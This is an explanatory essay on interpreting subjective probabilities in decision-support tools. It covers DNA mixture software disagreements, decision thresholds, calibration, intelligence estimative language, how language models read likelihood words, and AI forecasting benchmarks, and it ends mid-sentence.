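# AI decision support when probabilities are matters of judgement

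## What it means to interpret a probability

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, probability, summary or recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Hospitals and insurers have used such tools for decades, mostly on questions with a long record of similar cases. Other questions have no such record, or have several that disagree. Examples are whether a report means that a child is in danger, whether an alarm means an attack, and how likely a rival state is to act. A probability given in answer to such a question is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes a claim given their evidence. People have always supplied these numbers, often without saying so. Software now supplies them too, and by 2026 AI forecasters scored close to the best human forecasters on questions about world events.

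Interpreting a probability means working out what the number describes and what it justifies doing. A drug case from California shows how much interpretations can differ, even when the number comes from established software.

### Two programs and one plastic bag

Prosecutors in the case accused a man of possessing drugs, and at his request a laboratory tested two drug packages for DNA. Laboratories read such a sample by copying about twenty stretches of DNA, called loci, that vary from person to person. Everyone carries two variants, called alleles, at each locus, sometimes identical, and the instrument draws a peak for each allele it detects. The peaks are easy to read when a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person. These packages carried a small amount from at least two people. In samples like that, real alleles can fail to appear, noise can look like an allele, and nobody can see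 which person each peak came from. Probabilistic genotyping programs try many combinations of contributors and compute how probable the observed peaks would be under each.

Probabilistic genotyping systems output a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide for US judges, the top of the ratio is the probability of the DNA profile if the suspect contributed to the sample, and the bottom is its probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 supports including him as a contributor, and a ratio below 1 supports excluding him.

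The laboratory's program, STRmix, produced a ratio of 24 in favour of exclusion. For the same item, a rival program, TrueAllele, gave a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, reported both figures in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* and restated them in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (Thompson, 2023). Both programs favoured exclusion, but they differed on the strength of the evidence by a factor of at least 50,000.

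Most of that gap comes from one setting. Laboratories discard peaks below a certain height, measured in relative fluorescent units (rfu), because low peaks are often noise. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report in *Commentary on*, a reply to Thompson's article, that STRmix received 24 peaks because its threshold was 40 rfu. TrueAllele received 210. Perlin owns the company that sells TrueAllele, so he has a stake in the explanation, but he and his co-authors tested it by running STRmix at ten thresholds. The ratio for exclusion was 3.35 at 90 rfu and 30.5 million at 20 rfu. They conclude that more data gave more information, but their results only partly support this, because STRmix had more peaks at 10 rfu than at 20 and gave a weaker result, 4.8 million.

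*Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) reports a similar test by STRmix's developers. At 25 rfu, their program gave a likelihood ratio of about 125,000 in favour of exclusion, within a factor of about 13 of TrueAllele's. They drew a different conclusion, arguing that a laboratory sets its threshold when it validates the instrument, and sets it well above the noise because one false peak does more damage than one lost true peak. Lowering the threshold may add real signal or noise, and the new ratio does not show which. Thompson had wanted analysts to rerun such samples at several thresholds to see whether the result holds. The developers object that this leaves the analyst with several ratios, no principled way to choose among them, and a temptation to pick the one they prefer.

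Someone also has to choose how many people to assume are in the mixture. At 25 rfu, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 125,000 in favour of exclusion when two contributors were assumed, but only 20 when three were assumed. The developers saw no sign of a third person in the profile, so they put nearly all the weight on two, a weighting that *Comments arising* describes as subjective.

A gap of this size is probably not typical. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of mixture methods, reports that STRmix and an open-source program, EuroForMix, generally agree to within a factor of ten on mixtures. Yet *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a draft review by the US standards agency NIST, found that laboratories varied widely in how they interpreted the same mixtures. Sometimes programs disagree even about whether the evidence supports a match. In the murder case New York v. Hillary, STRmix gave about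 300,000 in favour of including the suspect, while Perlin reported in an email that TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match. *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024), a page by TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, claims that lower thresholds turned STRmix's result exculpatory in that case as well. STRmix's developers also suspect that the threshold is responsible, though they decline to pursue the point.

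Neither program uses machine learning in the usual sense. Scientists wrote down a model of how DNA produces peaks, and the software searches through the combinations that the model allows. The search method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws samples from a probability distribution and does not train on solved cases, although the Federal Judicial Center calls it "a type of machine learning". The distinction matters less than one might hope, because someone can inspect every assumption in such a model and still not know which of two answers to believe.

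### Frequencies, model outputs and beliefs

Three different things are called probabilities in that case. The first is a frequency, obtained by counting how often each allele occurs in a sample of the population, and anyone can repeat the count. The second is the likelihood ratio, the output of a model that combines those frequencies with assumptions about noise, drop-out and the number of contributors. It changes when the assumptions change. The third is the developers' confidence that there were only two contributors, which is a subjective probability. It rests on evidence, but another expert could hold a different one without making a counting error.

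Some statisticians think the last category includes the other two. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, David Spiegelhalter regards a numerical probability as constructed from judgements and "(often doubtful) assumptions". The slogan that probability does not exist comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Costa (2026) argues in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that de Finetti denied only that probability is a property of the world, as mass is. Andrew Gelman, another statistician, replies to Spiegelhalter in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) that the same charge would apply to almost any mathematics used to describe something. In his view, a model is worth using because people can compare its predictions with reality and correct it where the two differ.

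This dispute changes little for someone who has to act on a probability. Even if the probability is a judgement, it can be a good or a bad one. FlowingData's *Probability does not exist* reproduces a passage in which Spiegelhalter says he would give 50–50 odds both for a coin he had examined carefully and for one produced by a shady stranger, but would feel more justified about the first. A tool that displays only "50%" doesn't show users this difference in justification.

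### Combining evidence with what came before

A likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the suspect's DNA is in the sample. To get there, someone has to say how probable it was before the test. That starting figure is the prior, and the figure after the evidence is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

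posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator thought it 90% probable that the man's DNA was on the bag, which means prior odds of 9 to 1. STRmix's result divides those odds by 24, which leaves 0.375 to 1, or a probability of about 27%. TrueAllele's lower figure divides them by 1.2 million, which leaves a probability of less than one in 100,000. If the investigator had started at 50%, the probabilities would have been 4% and about one in 1.2 million.

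Almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion when combined with TrueAllele's ratio, but with STRmix's ratio the conclusion depends heavily on what the investigator believed beforehand, which no laboratory can supply. People often leave out that prior belief and mistakenly read a ratio of 24 as odds of 24 to 1 that the man did not contribute. That is correct only if they started at even odds.

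### The reference class problem

The usual advice for choosing a prior is to find a group of similar past cases (the reference class) and count how often the outcome occurred in it (the base rate). But every case belongs to many groups.

Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit patients the day after they go home, to catch complications that would otherwise bring them back as emergencies. Anna has just had an operation after which 6% of patients came back within a month. She also lives alone and takes a blood thinner, and 14% of patients with those two features came back. The hospital calculated both rates correctly from thousands of records. Anna's risk is 6% by one count and 14% by the other, and rechecking the arithmetic won't settle which rate to use.

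The obvious remedy is to look only at patients who share all of these features, but there are just eleven, of whom one came back. That is 9%, but with so few patients the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. A narrower class contains patients more like Anna, but fewer of them. A statistical model can also use data from partly similar patients, which often helps a great deal, but whoever chose the model's variables also chose which similarities count. The same problem arose in the DNA case, where TrueAllele's fourteenfold range, from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, came from a choice between reference populations.

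### When a probability is high enough to act on

Whether the gap between 6% and 14% matters depends on what the hospital stands to lose. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, here a visit to someone who would have been fine, and M the cost of a miss, a patient who needed the visit and did not get it. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the probability of the outcome is p, then visiting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not visiting costs p × M. Visiting is the cheaper policy when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging gives the decision threshold:

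p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a visit is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Anna should therefore get a visit if we use the class that puts her risk at 14%, but not if we use the one that puts it at 6%.

The choice of class changes the decision only when a miss is between roughly six and sixteen times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were only five times as bad, the threshold would be about 17% and neither class would justify a visit. At twenty times, it would be just under 5% and both would. Checking this is useful before anyone spends a week refining an estimate. The threshold also reflects a value judgement about how bad each error is. A tool that prints "high risk" uses a threshold, so somebody has already made that judgement, perhaps a developer who never met the people affected by either error.

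New information about Anna can raise her probability above the threshold for a visit. Suppose a nurse phones her and she sounds confused, and that such confusion is twice as common among patients who later come back as among those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so prior odds of 6 to 94 become 12 to 94, a probability of just over 11%. A visit is now justified even if we start from the lower base rate. The estimate of "twice as common" probably came from the nurse's experience, because few hospitals record how patients sound on the phone.

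### Why one outcome settles nothing

Whether or not Anna returns to hospital within a month of going home, the result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If she returns, the person who said 6% can point out that about one such patient in seventeen does. The same holds for a 20% chance of war or a 70% chance that an alarm is false, which is why people can defend bad forecasts of unique events indefinitely.

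Testing has to use many forecasts together. One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the events that a forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% should happen. *Comments arising* makes the point about DNA software with an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. When two weather forecasters disagree, their listeners learn only that forecasts can differ. With a record of the last thousand days, the listeners could judge whom to believe. For DNA programs, that record has to come from samples that laboratories mix themselves, because, as the Federal Judicial Center notes, casework has no known true answer for checking a likelihood ratio.

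Users of risk tools often miss that calibration does not solve the reference class problem. One hospital could score every patient by type of operation, and another could score the same patients by living arrangements and medication. Both sets of scores could be perfectly calibrated, even though Anna gets 6% from one and 14% from the other. A forecaster can even achieve calibration by giving every patient the overall average, which does not help anyone decide whom to visit.

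The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises that kind of caution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If 10% of patients come back, a forecaster who says 10% for everyone scores 0.09. A second forecaster sorts the patients into two equal groups, says 2% for one and 18% for the other, and is right about both rates. She scores 0.0836. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second also separates the patients who need attention from those who do not. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes, so she has no incentive to shade a number up or down.

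These differences are small, so they take many outcomes to detect. If 14% of patients like Anna come back, a forecaster who says 14% for all of them will have an average Brier score of about 0.120, and one who says 6% will have about 0.127. It takes around 300 outcomes before that gap is twice its standard error, the usual rough sign that it is more than luck. A busy hospital records that many outcomes within months, but nobody will ever have that many for forecasts of missile attacks.

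### Where judgement enters, and how good it is

People use judgement when they supply a probability, apply it to a case and act on it. In the California case, the ratio depended partly on the laboratory's threshold and the assumed number of contributors. Applying the ratio also took judgement, because STRmix's developers had doubts about how the bag had been stored and handled, and even certainty about whose DNA was on it would have been weak evidence of who possessed the drugs. The prosecutor then dropped the more serious charge and offered a plea, which Perlin, Butt and Wilson credit to the DNA evidence. The case ended in March 2023 without a trial.

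Research gives little support for letting experienced people have the last word at each point. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as success in training and relapse into crime. The rules did as well or better in all but one. Grove and colleagues (2000) did the same for 136 studies from medicine and psychology, and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. Experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage, and they did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

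Much of the explanation is that a rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time and keeps the weights that past outcomes support, while a person's weights drift with mood and with the last memorable case. These studies needed checkable outcomes and enough past cases to build a rule from, so they provide little direct evidence about questions without such a record, where a rule's numbers would themselves be someone's judgement. Still, they remove any presumption that people are better at those questions.

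Meehl himself described the exception that defenders of human judgement now cite. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would set the equation aside. The broken leg is case information, something the person knows about this case that the tool was not given, and setting the equation aside because of it is an override. This override is a good one because the likelihood ratio is so large. A broken leg is so much rarer among people on their way to the cinema than among people staying at home that it outweighs prior odds of 9 to 1. The confused voice on the phone had a ratio of only 2, which would have barely changed those odds.

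Most of what people notice about a case is a weak reason to depart from a statistical estimate, though it seldom seems weak to the person who noticed it. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical rule found too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones.

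## Intelligence estimates and the words used for likelihood

Intelligence analysts rarely have a statistical rule for estimating probabilities. They judge how likely something is from intercepted calls, photographs and informants' reports, then report that judgement, usually in words, to someone who has to act on it. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him numbers instead, but he found them no easier to interpret.

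### The house in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, the CIA was watching a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its operatives had reportedly followed a man they believed had once been Osama bin Laden's courier. The man had said in a phone call that he was back "with the same people as before". Nobody had a record of similar houses from which to calculate a base rate, and much of the evidence would also have fitted a compound occupied by a drug dealer, another terrorist or a rich recluse.

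In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) used published accounts of the meetings to compile the estimates Obama heard of the chance that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a "Red Team" told to argue against the evidence said 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about even. A week after the raid, he called it a "55-45 situation" on television (clip replayed by WUSF, 2014).

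Friedman and Zeckhauser think that the president should have averaged the numbers. Imagine two urns that you cannot tell apart, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%, and a prize if you draw red. You are equally likely to pick either urn, so your chance of winning is 60%, and betting as if it were anything else would contradict your own beliefs. A president who finds 40% and 80% equally credible is in the same position. If he finds the higher figure twice as credible, the answer is 67%. With equal weights, the four figures 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%, well above the president's estimate of 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also give less weight to the Red Team, whose job was to be sceptical.

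Averaging can be badly wrong when the advisers have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. By Bayes' rule, the first fact has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and the second about 13. If they are independent signs of an attack, together they raise the probability to 84%. This was probably a small problem in the Abbottabad meetings, because Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and attributed their different estimates to past experience. His own experience included the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons nine years earlier.

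In *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from their book on uncertainty, John Kay and Mervyn King argue that Obama did not mean a probability of one half, but understood that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. They may be right about what he meant, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. But he still had to choose, and ordering the raid made sense only if he thought the chance of success was worth the risk of raiding the wrong house.

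If we take his figure literally, his decision threshold was no higher than about 50%, and any estimate from there up to 95% would have led to the same order. Better arithmetic would have changed the decision only if it had lowered his estimate to near the Red Team's figure. We can learn little about who had judged the evidence best from the fact that bin Laden was in the house.

### Likelihood and confidence

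Friedman and Zeckhauser's second complaint is that the advisers confused likelihood with confidence. Likelihood here is the probability that bin Laden is in the house. Analytic confidence is how sound a basis the analysts have for that number. In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser describe it as a judgement about an estimate's quality before anyone can check its accuracy. An analyst can estimate 50% with high confidence after studying all the evidence, or with low confidence because she knows nothing.

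The spread of numbers in the meetings gave Obama some idea of both likelihood and confidence, but he could not separate the two. The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called the figures "percentages of confidence". For someone who has to act now, "between 40% and 80%" and "60%" justify the same decision, unless there is reason to favour one end of the range. The width of the range matters when the decision can wait. Someone who hears "somewhere between 0% and 100%" should probably look for more evidence, but there may be none left to find if the estimate is a well-researched 50%.

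Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to say how much an estimate could change, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in a particular house at 70%. In one of their invented scenarios, all sources are exhausted, and after another month of study the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely. In another, there is a 35% chance of proving within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he is not, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. In both scenarios, the possible later estimates must average 70%, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should already have raised it.

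With a decision threshold of 50%, waiting is useless in the first scenario, since every possible result still favours a raid. In the second, waiting gives a 15% chance of avoiding a raid on a stranger's home. The president would have to weigh that against the chance that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves. Labels such as "medium confidence" do not help him with that choice.

### From "serious possibility" to fixed bands

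Analysts usually express likelihood in words, and an American estimate from March 1951 showed how little agreement there was about what those words meant. The analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA's estimates office, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

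In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed attaching numbers to a handful of phrases. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take about 6. His colleagues did not take it up. The US intelligence agencies now have a scale of this kind in Intelligence Community Directive 203, known as ICD 203:

| Term in ICD 203 | Alternative term | Probability |
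|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, analysts may not state a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, precisely because readers confuse them.

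Fixed bands would have prevented Kent's embarrassment, but they are still imprecise. "Unlikely" covers everything from one chance in five to nearly even odds. The scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that "remote" can describe a risk of one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million, and a government would prepare very differently for each. Other countries also use different bands. On the 2019 version of the British scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%, so a 42% chance that an American analyst calls "unlikely" would be a "realistic possibility" to a British one.

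Readers may also ignore the scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports of the UN's climate panel, which uses similar fixed terms. The probabilities the volunteers assigned to these terms differed considerably from the official ones, even when they could consult the official table. Their answers were closer when a number stood next to the word in the sentence.

### How language models read the same words

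Language models now read and write these phrases too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models from six companies on eleven expressions, from "impossible" through "possible" and "even chance" to "certain". They gave each model one expression at a time and asked for a number from 0 to 100, repeating each expression ten times. They compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

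The models put the words in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean barely above zero and others take it to mean about fifty-fifty. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word.

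Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were exact opposites. People's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models were on average between five and six points higher per word. For "probable" and "improbable", they were three or four points higher. Petridis and colleagues suspect that the shift is larger for negative words, but the difference was only about two points and could be chance. A five-point shift is small compared with the 25-point range for "unlikely" in ICD 203.

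Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent, but it did not remove the shift and caused some strange failures. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, sometimes rated "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50, and once at 90 after reversing the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1 because it had estimated how often the question's text would occur in ordinary writing.

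In a further test, the researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a fresh query what number the word meant. They ran 150 trials per model. A model that converts 30 to "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 22 has an error of 8. A model that always returns 50 would have an average error of 25. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that returns only k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k, which is 1.7 for fifteen numbers.

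The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family as Opus. Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and the researchers could not distinguish the results of one of them, Mistral-7B, from chance. Larger models usually did better within a family, though there were few to compare. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers for secrecy should therefore test that model rather than rely on results for large ones.

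These results are for words without a claim attached, with one wording of the question and human averages that are decades old. In a report, the word describes a particular claim, and the model may have its own opinion of that claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem and colleagues asked models how probable a speaker thought something was when the speaker had called it, say, "likely". The right answer depends only on the speaker, but the models gave a higher number when they themselves believed the claim and a lower one when they did not. People made the same mistake to a much smaller degree. The models tested are now old, so it is worth checking whether current ones still do this before using them to summarise anyone's judgement.

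### One "unlikely" from analyst to minister

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had produced such a report, and that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Most of the work given to AI will probably be more routine, such as condensing twenty reports into a page.

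Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 22% chance that a neighbouring army will cross the border this month, and writes that an attack is "unlikely". A model summarises her report for a minister, who must decide whether to bring embassy families home. He considers a missed attack three times as bad as a needless evacuation, so his threshold for evacuating is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. He would leave the families there if he used the analyst's 22% estimate.

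If the summary repeats "unlikely", the minister will interpret the word in his own way, as he would have without the model. If the model replaces the word with a number, it can change his decision. A number five points higher than the analyst meant would be 27%, and the middle of the ICD 203 band would be 32 or 33%. Either figure is high enough for him to bring the families home. It would also look like the analyst's own calculation, although she never gave a number.

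Replacing one likelihood word with another can do more damage. A summary that calls an attack "possible" is not false, but one minister may read that as a 2% chance and another as a 50% chance.

Petridis and colleagues warn that readers take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model meant. When the model is summarising an analyst's judgement, this can partly cancel an earlier error. The model takes the analyst's "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the analyst meant, but it repeats the word, and the minister then reads it as lower again. If the model gives a number instead, the minister's reading no longer offsets the model's error.

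The mistake that Belem and colleagues found would be harder to notice. Suppose the model has also been given press reports of tank movements, and its own estimate of the chance of an attack is 60%. It may then report the analyst's view as 35% next to that estimate. The minister would treat the two figures as separate opinions that both give cause for worry, although part of the analyst's 35% came from the model. This example combines results from separate experiments, so the size of the error in real summaries is unknown. The simplest protection is for analysts to record a number and for the software to copy it along with the original sentence.

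### How accurate analysts are, and what officials will trust

Even a faithful summary of an intelligence estimate can be no more accurate than the estimate itself. The best evidence on how accurate such estimates are comes from Canada, where one government intelligence unit had its analysts attach numbers to their forecasts. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. The analysts, especially the senior ones, were good at separating events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was excessive caution. Events they called probable happened more often than they said, and events they called improbable happened less often. They were more cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

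The forecasts came from a single unit and many of the questions were easy, so the result is of little use for predicting how accurate analysts would be in another case like Abbottabad. But it is evidence against the idea that analysts are mostly guessing.

Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), a study from the United States, was less flattering. It compared analysts' reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff bet points on the same questions. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points closer to the truth. But because the reports expressed likelihood in words, the researchers had five other analysts read them and write down the probabilities they seemed to imply. Those readers had first stated their own forecasts, and their readings of the reports correlated strongly with what they already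 believed, which is much the same mistake Belem and colleagues found in language models. The market may therefore have been more accurate only than the readers' interpretations, not than the reports themselves.

Officials may not act on what a machine tells them, however well AI forecasters now score. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this for the British government in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, working at CETaS, a security research centre in the Alan Turing Institute. They interviewed 30 analysts and officials, individually or in groups, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election using invented output from a machine-learning classifier.

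The officials questioned the AI's output much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that a system had detected an event than that it had found the cause. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but wanted evidence that a person could understand before doing anything drastic. None of them was comfortable with a model whose workings nobody could explain.

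Some of this caution is sensible, though the officials seem to have applied it unevenly. Decision-makers normally take an analyst's confidence rating at face value, and few agencies keep the records needed to check whether they should. A second source helps only if it is independent, and the analyst's 35% in the example was not. The exercise was also small, its scenario was invented, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to weaken as people became used to AI.

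They also suggest a way to inform decision-makers of a model's technical limits. Analysts would summarise the model's error rates and other measurements as two ratings, accuracy and consistency, and then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help determine both the likelihood word and the statement of confidence in the final report. Ministers would not have to read a page of statistics, but the confusion of 2011 could return. A minister who reads "unlikely" could not tell whether the evidence pointed against an attack or whether the analyst had toned down a warning because the software was unreliable.

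*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts too may give them too much weight. In *AI and Expertise*, published in the same journal in September, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin described intelligence as something that decision-makers delegate. They cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so they rely on others to observe and to interpret what was observed. On that view, an analyst who asks a model to interpret reports is delegating a second time, which the decision-maker never agreed to and may not know about. Delegating a translation or a search is less of a concern, because the analyst can check the result against the original. If the model also decides what "unlikely" meant in a report, the analyst may be able to check that only by asking the person who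 wrote it.

### Letting confidence decide how far to trust the analyst

ICD 203 standardises how analysts express a probability but does not help them arrive at one. Jackisch (2026), of the Methodology Lab at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a rule for this in a November preprint, *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*. He starts from the complaint that analysts neglect base rates. His rule takes the base rate and adjusts it towards the probability that the analyst would give from the details of the case. Her analytic confidence determines the size of the adjustment.

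Confidence rests on the quantity of the evidence, its quality, the analyst's expertise and how predictable this kind of event is. Jackisch does not claim that the mathematics is new. Statisticians have long pulled uncertain estimates towards the average of a group, and he wants to turn the practice into a routine that analysts can explain to their readers. The simplest formula that fits his description is

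final estimate = base rate + c × (analyst's estimate − base rate)

where c runs from 0, for no confidence, to 1, for complete confidence. Suppose that 10% of comparable troop build-ups ended in an invasion, and that an analyst who has studied this one says 60%. Her evidence is thin and comes from a source with a mixed record, so c is 0.3. The final estimate is 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 25%, which is "unlikely" in ICD 203. With excellent evidence and a c of 0.8, it would be 50%, a roughly even chance.

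This is a reasonable way to limit the influence of a vivid story, and it makes the analyst state what she is departing from. It would also suit a model in the analyst's place, provided that the confidence value c varies with the question. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the first days of the Middle East war that began in late February. They chose 11 moments, gave the models only the news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions that later events could help to answer. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on political signals and unstable leadership. A single value of c for a model would therefore be too low for its view of oil supplies or too high for its view of a new leader's intentions.

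The rule has several weak points, and the most familiar is the choice of reference class. Suppose that invasions followed 40% of build-ups in which the army also set up field hospitals, as it has here. Using this narrower class raises the final estimate from 25% to 46% if c is 0.3, but only from 50% to 56% if c is 0.8. The choice of class matters most when the analyst knows least about the case, which is also when she is least able to choose well.

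The rule can also count the same doubts twice. If the analyst reached 60% by starting from the 10% base rate and allowing for her unreliable source, her figure needs no further correction, but the rule still cuts it to 25%. A reader who sees "low confidence" may discount it a third time. And since analysts largely judge their own confidence, an analyst who wants her estimate to carry more weight can claim higher confidence.

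The formula works poorly for rare events. Suppose the base rate is one in a thousand, the analyst says 60% and c is 0.3. The result is 18%, and it would still be 18% if the base rate were one in a hundred thousand. The base rate has almost no effect in the kind of case where people most need reminding of it. Applying the same weights to the logarithm of the odds gives slightly under 1% for the one-in-a-thousand base rate. An agency that adopted the rule would have to choose between these versions, and for a possible nuclear launch that choice would affect the result more than the analyst's estimate would.

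Whether the rule would improve real forecasts depends on the errors analysts make. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, so their 80% forecasts usually needed to be raised, but with a base rate of 10% this rule would lower them. An agency with a similar archive could test the rule by adding base rates to old forecasts, applying the rule and comparing the Brier scores before and after. Most agencies would first have to start recording their forecasts as numerical probabilities.

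## AI forecasters compared with skilled human forecasters

Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask resolvable questions, whose answers will be known by a stated date, and score every probability that entrants give. Most intelligence agencies lack this kind of record. AI systems have entered these tournaments in large numbers since 2024, and their results allow a fairly direct test of a common argument about what software cannot do.

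### The argument from theory

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from data, whereas people reason from theories about causes. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In October 1903, a New York Times editorial guessed that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the long record of failures gave this guess some support. The Wright brothers flew that December. The record would have given them no reason to continue, but they had a theory of what a pilot needed to control. When the published figures for lift did not match their gliders' performance, they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements.

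Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the available evidence. Such a belief can help people choose an experiment that produces new data. A system that learns only from existing records would have no basis for choosing that experiment.

A related argument draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. An insurer faces risk because it can count how many houses burn down each year, while someone founding a new kind of business faces uncertainty because there are no similar cases to count. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend and colleagues argue that giving AI more data and computing power cannot remove this uncertainty, partly because the future depends on choices that people have not yet made. For example, a leader who learns that everyone expects an attack in spring can wait until summer. If AI can use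 only past patterns, it should do worst on the questions that governments most want answered.

This is a serious argument, but it needs another premise. Knightian uncertainty affects human forecasters too, since they have no similar cases to count either. The argument favours people only if their theories give them better probabilities, and the Wright brothers are weak evidence of that because we chose them knowing they had succeeded. Samuel Langley also had a theory and government money, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903. Anyone deciding then which inventor to back needed to judge how likely each inventor's theory was to be right.

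Tournaments can test the argument's forecasting claim, that skilled people give better probabilities than AI for new situations, but not its claim about discovery, which is that AI could not have thought of the wind tunnel.

### How ForecastBench works

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times (2026) describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary participants could 60 days ahead. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, notes that no model can have seen the answers in training, because the events have not happened yet.

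Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics on subjects such as share prices, economic indicators and armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from four public sites where people bet on events or forecast them. Entrants receive each market question with the site's current probability, usually called the price, which is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due.

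The organisers convert Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100, which they call the Brier Index:

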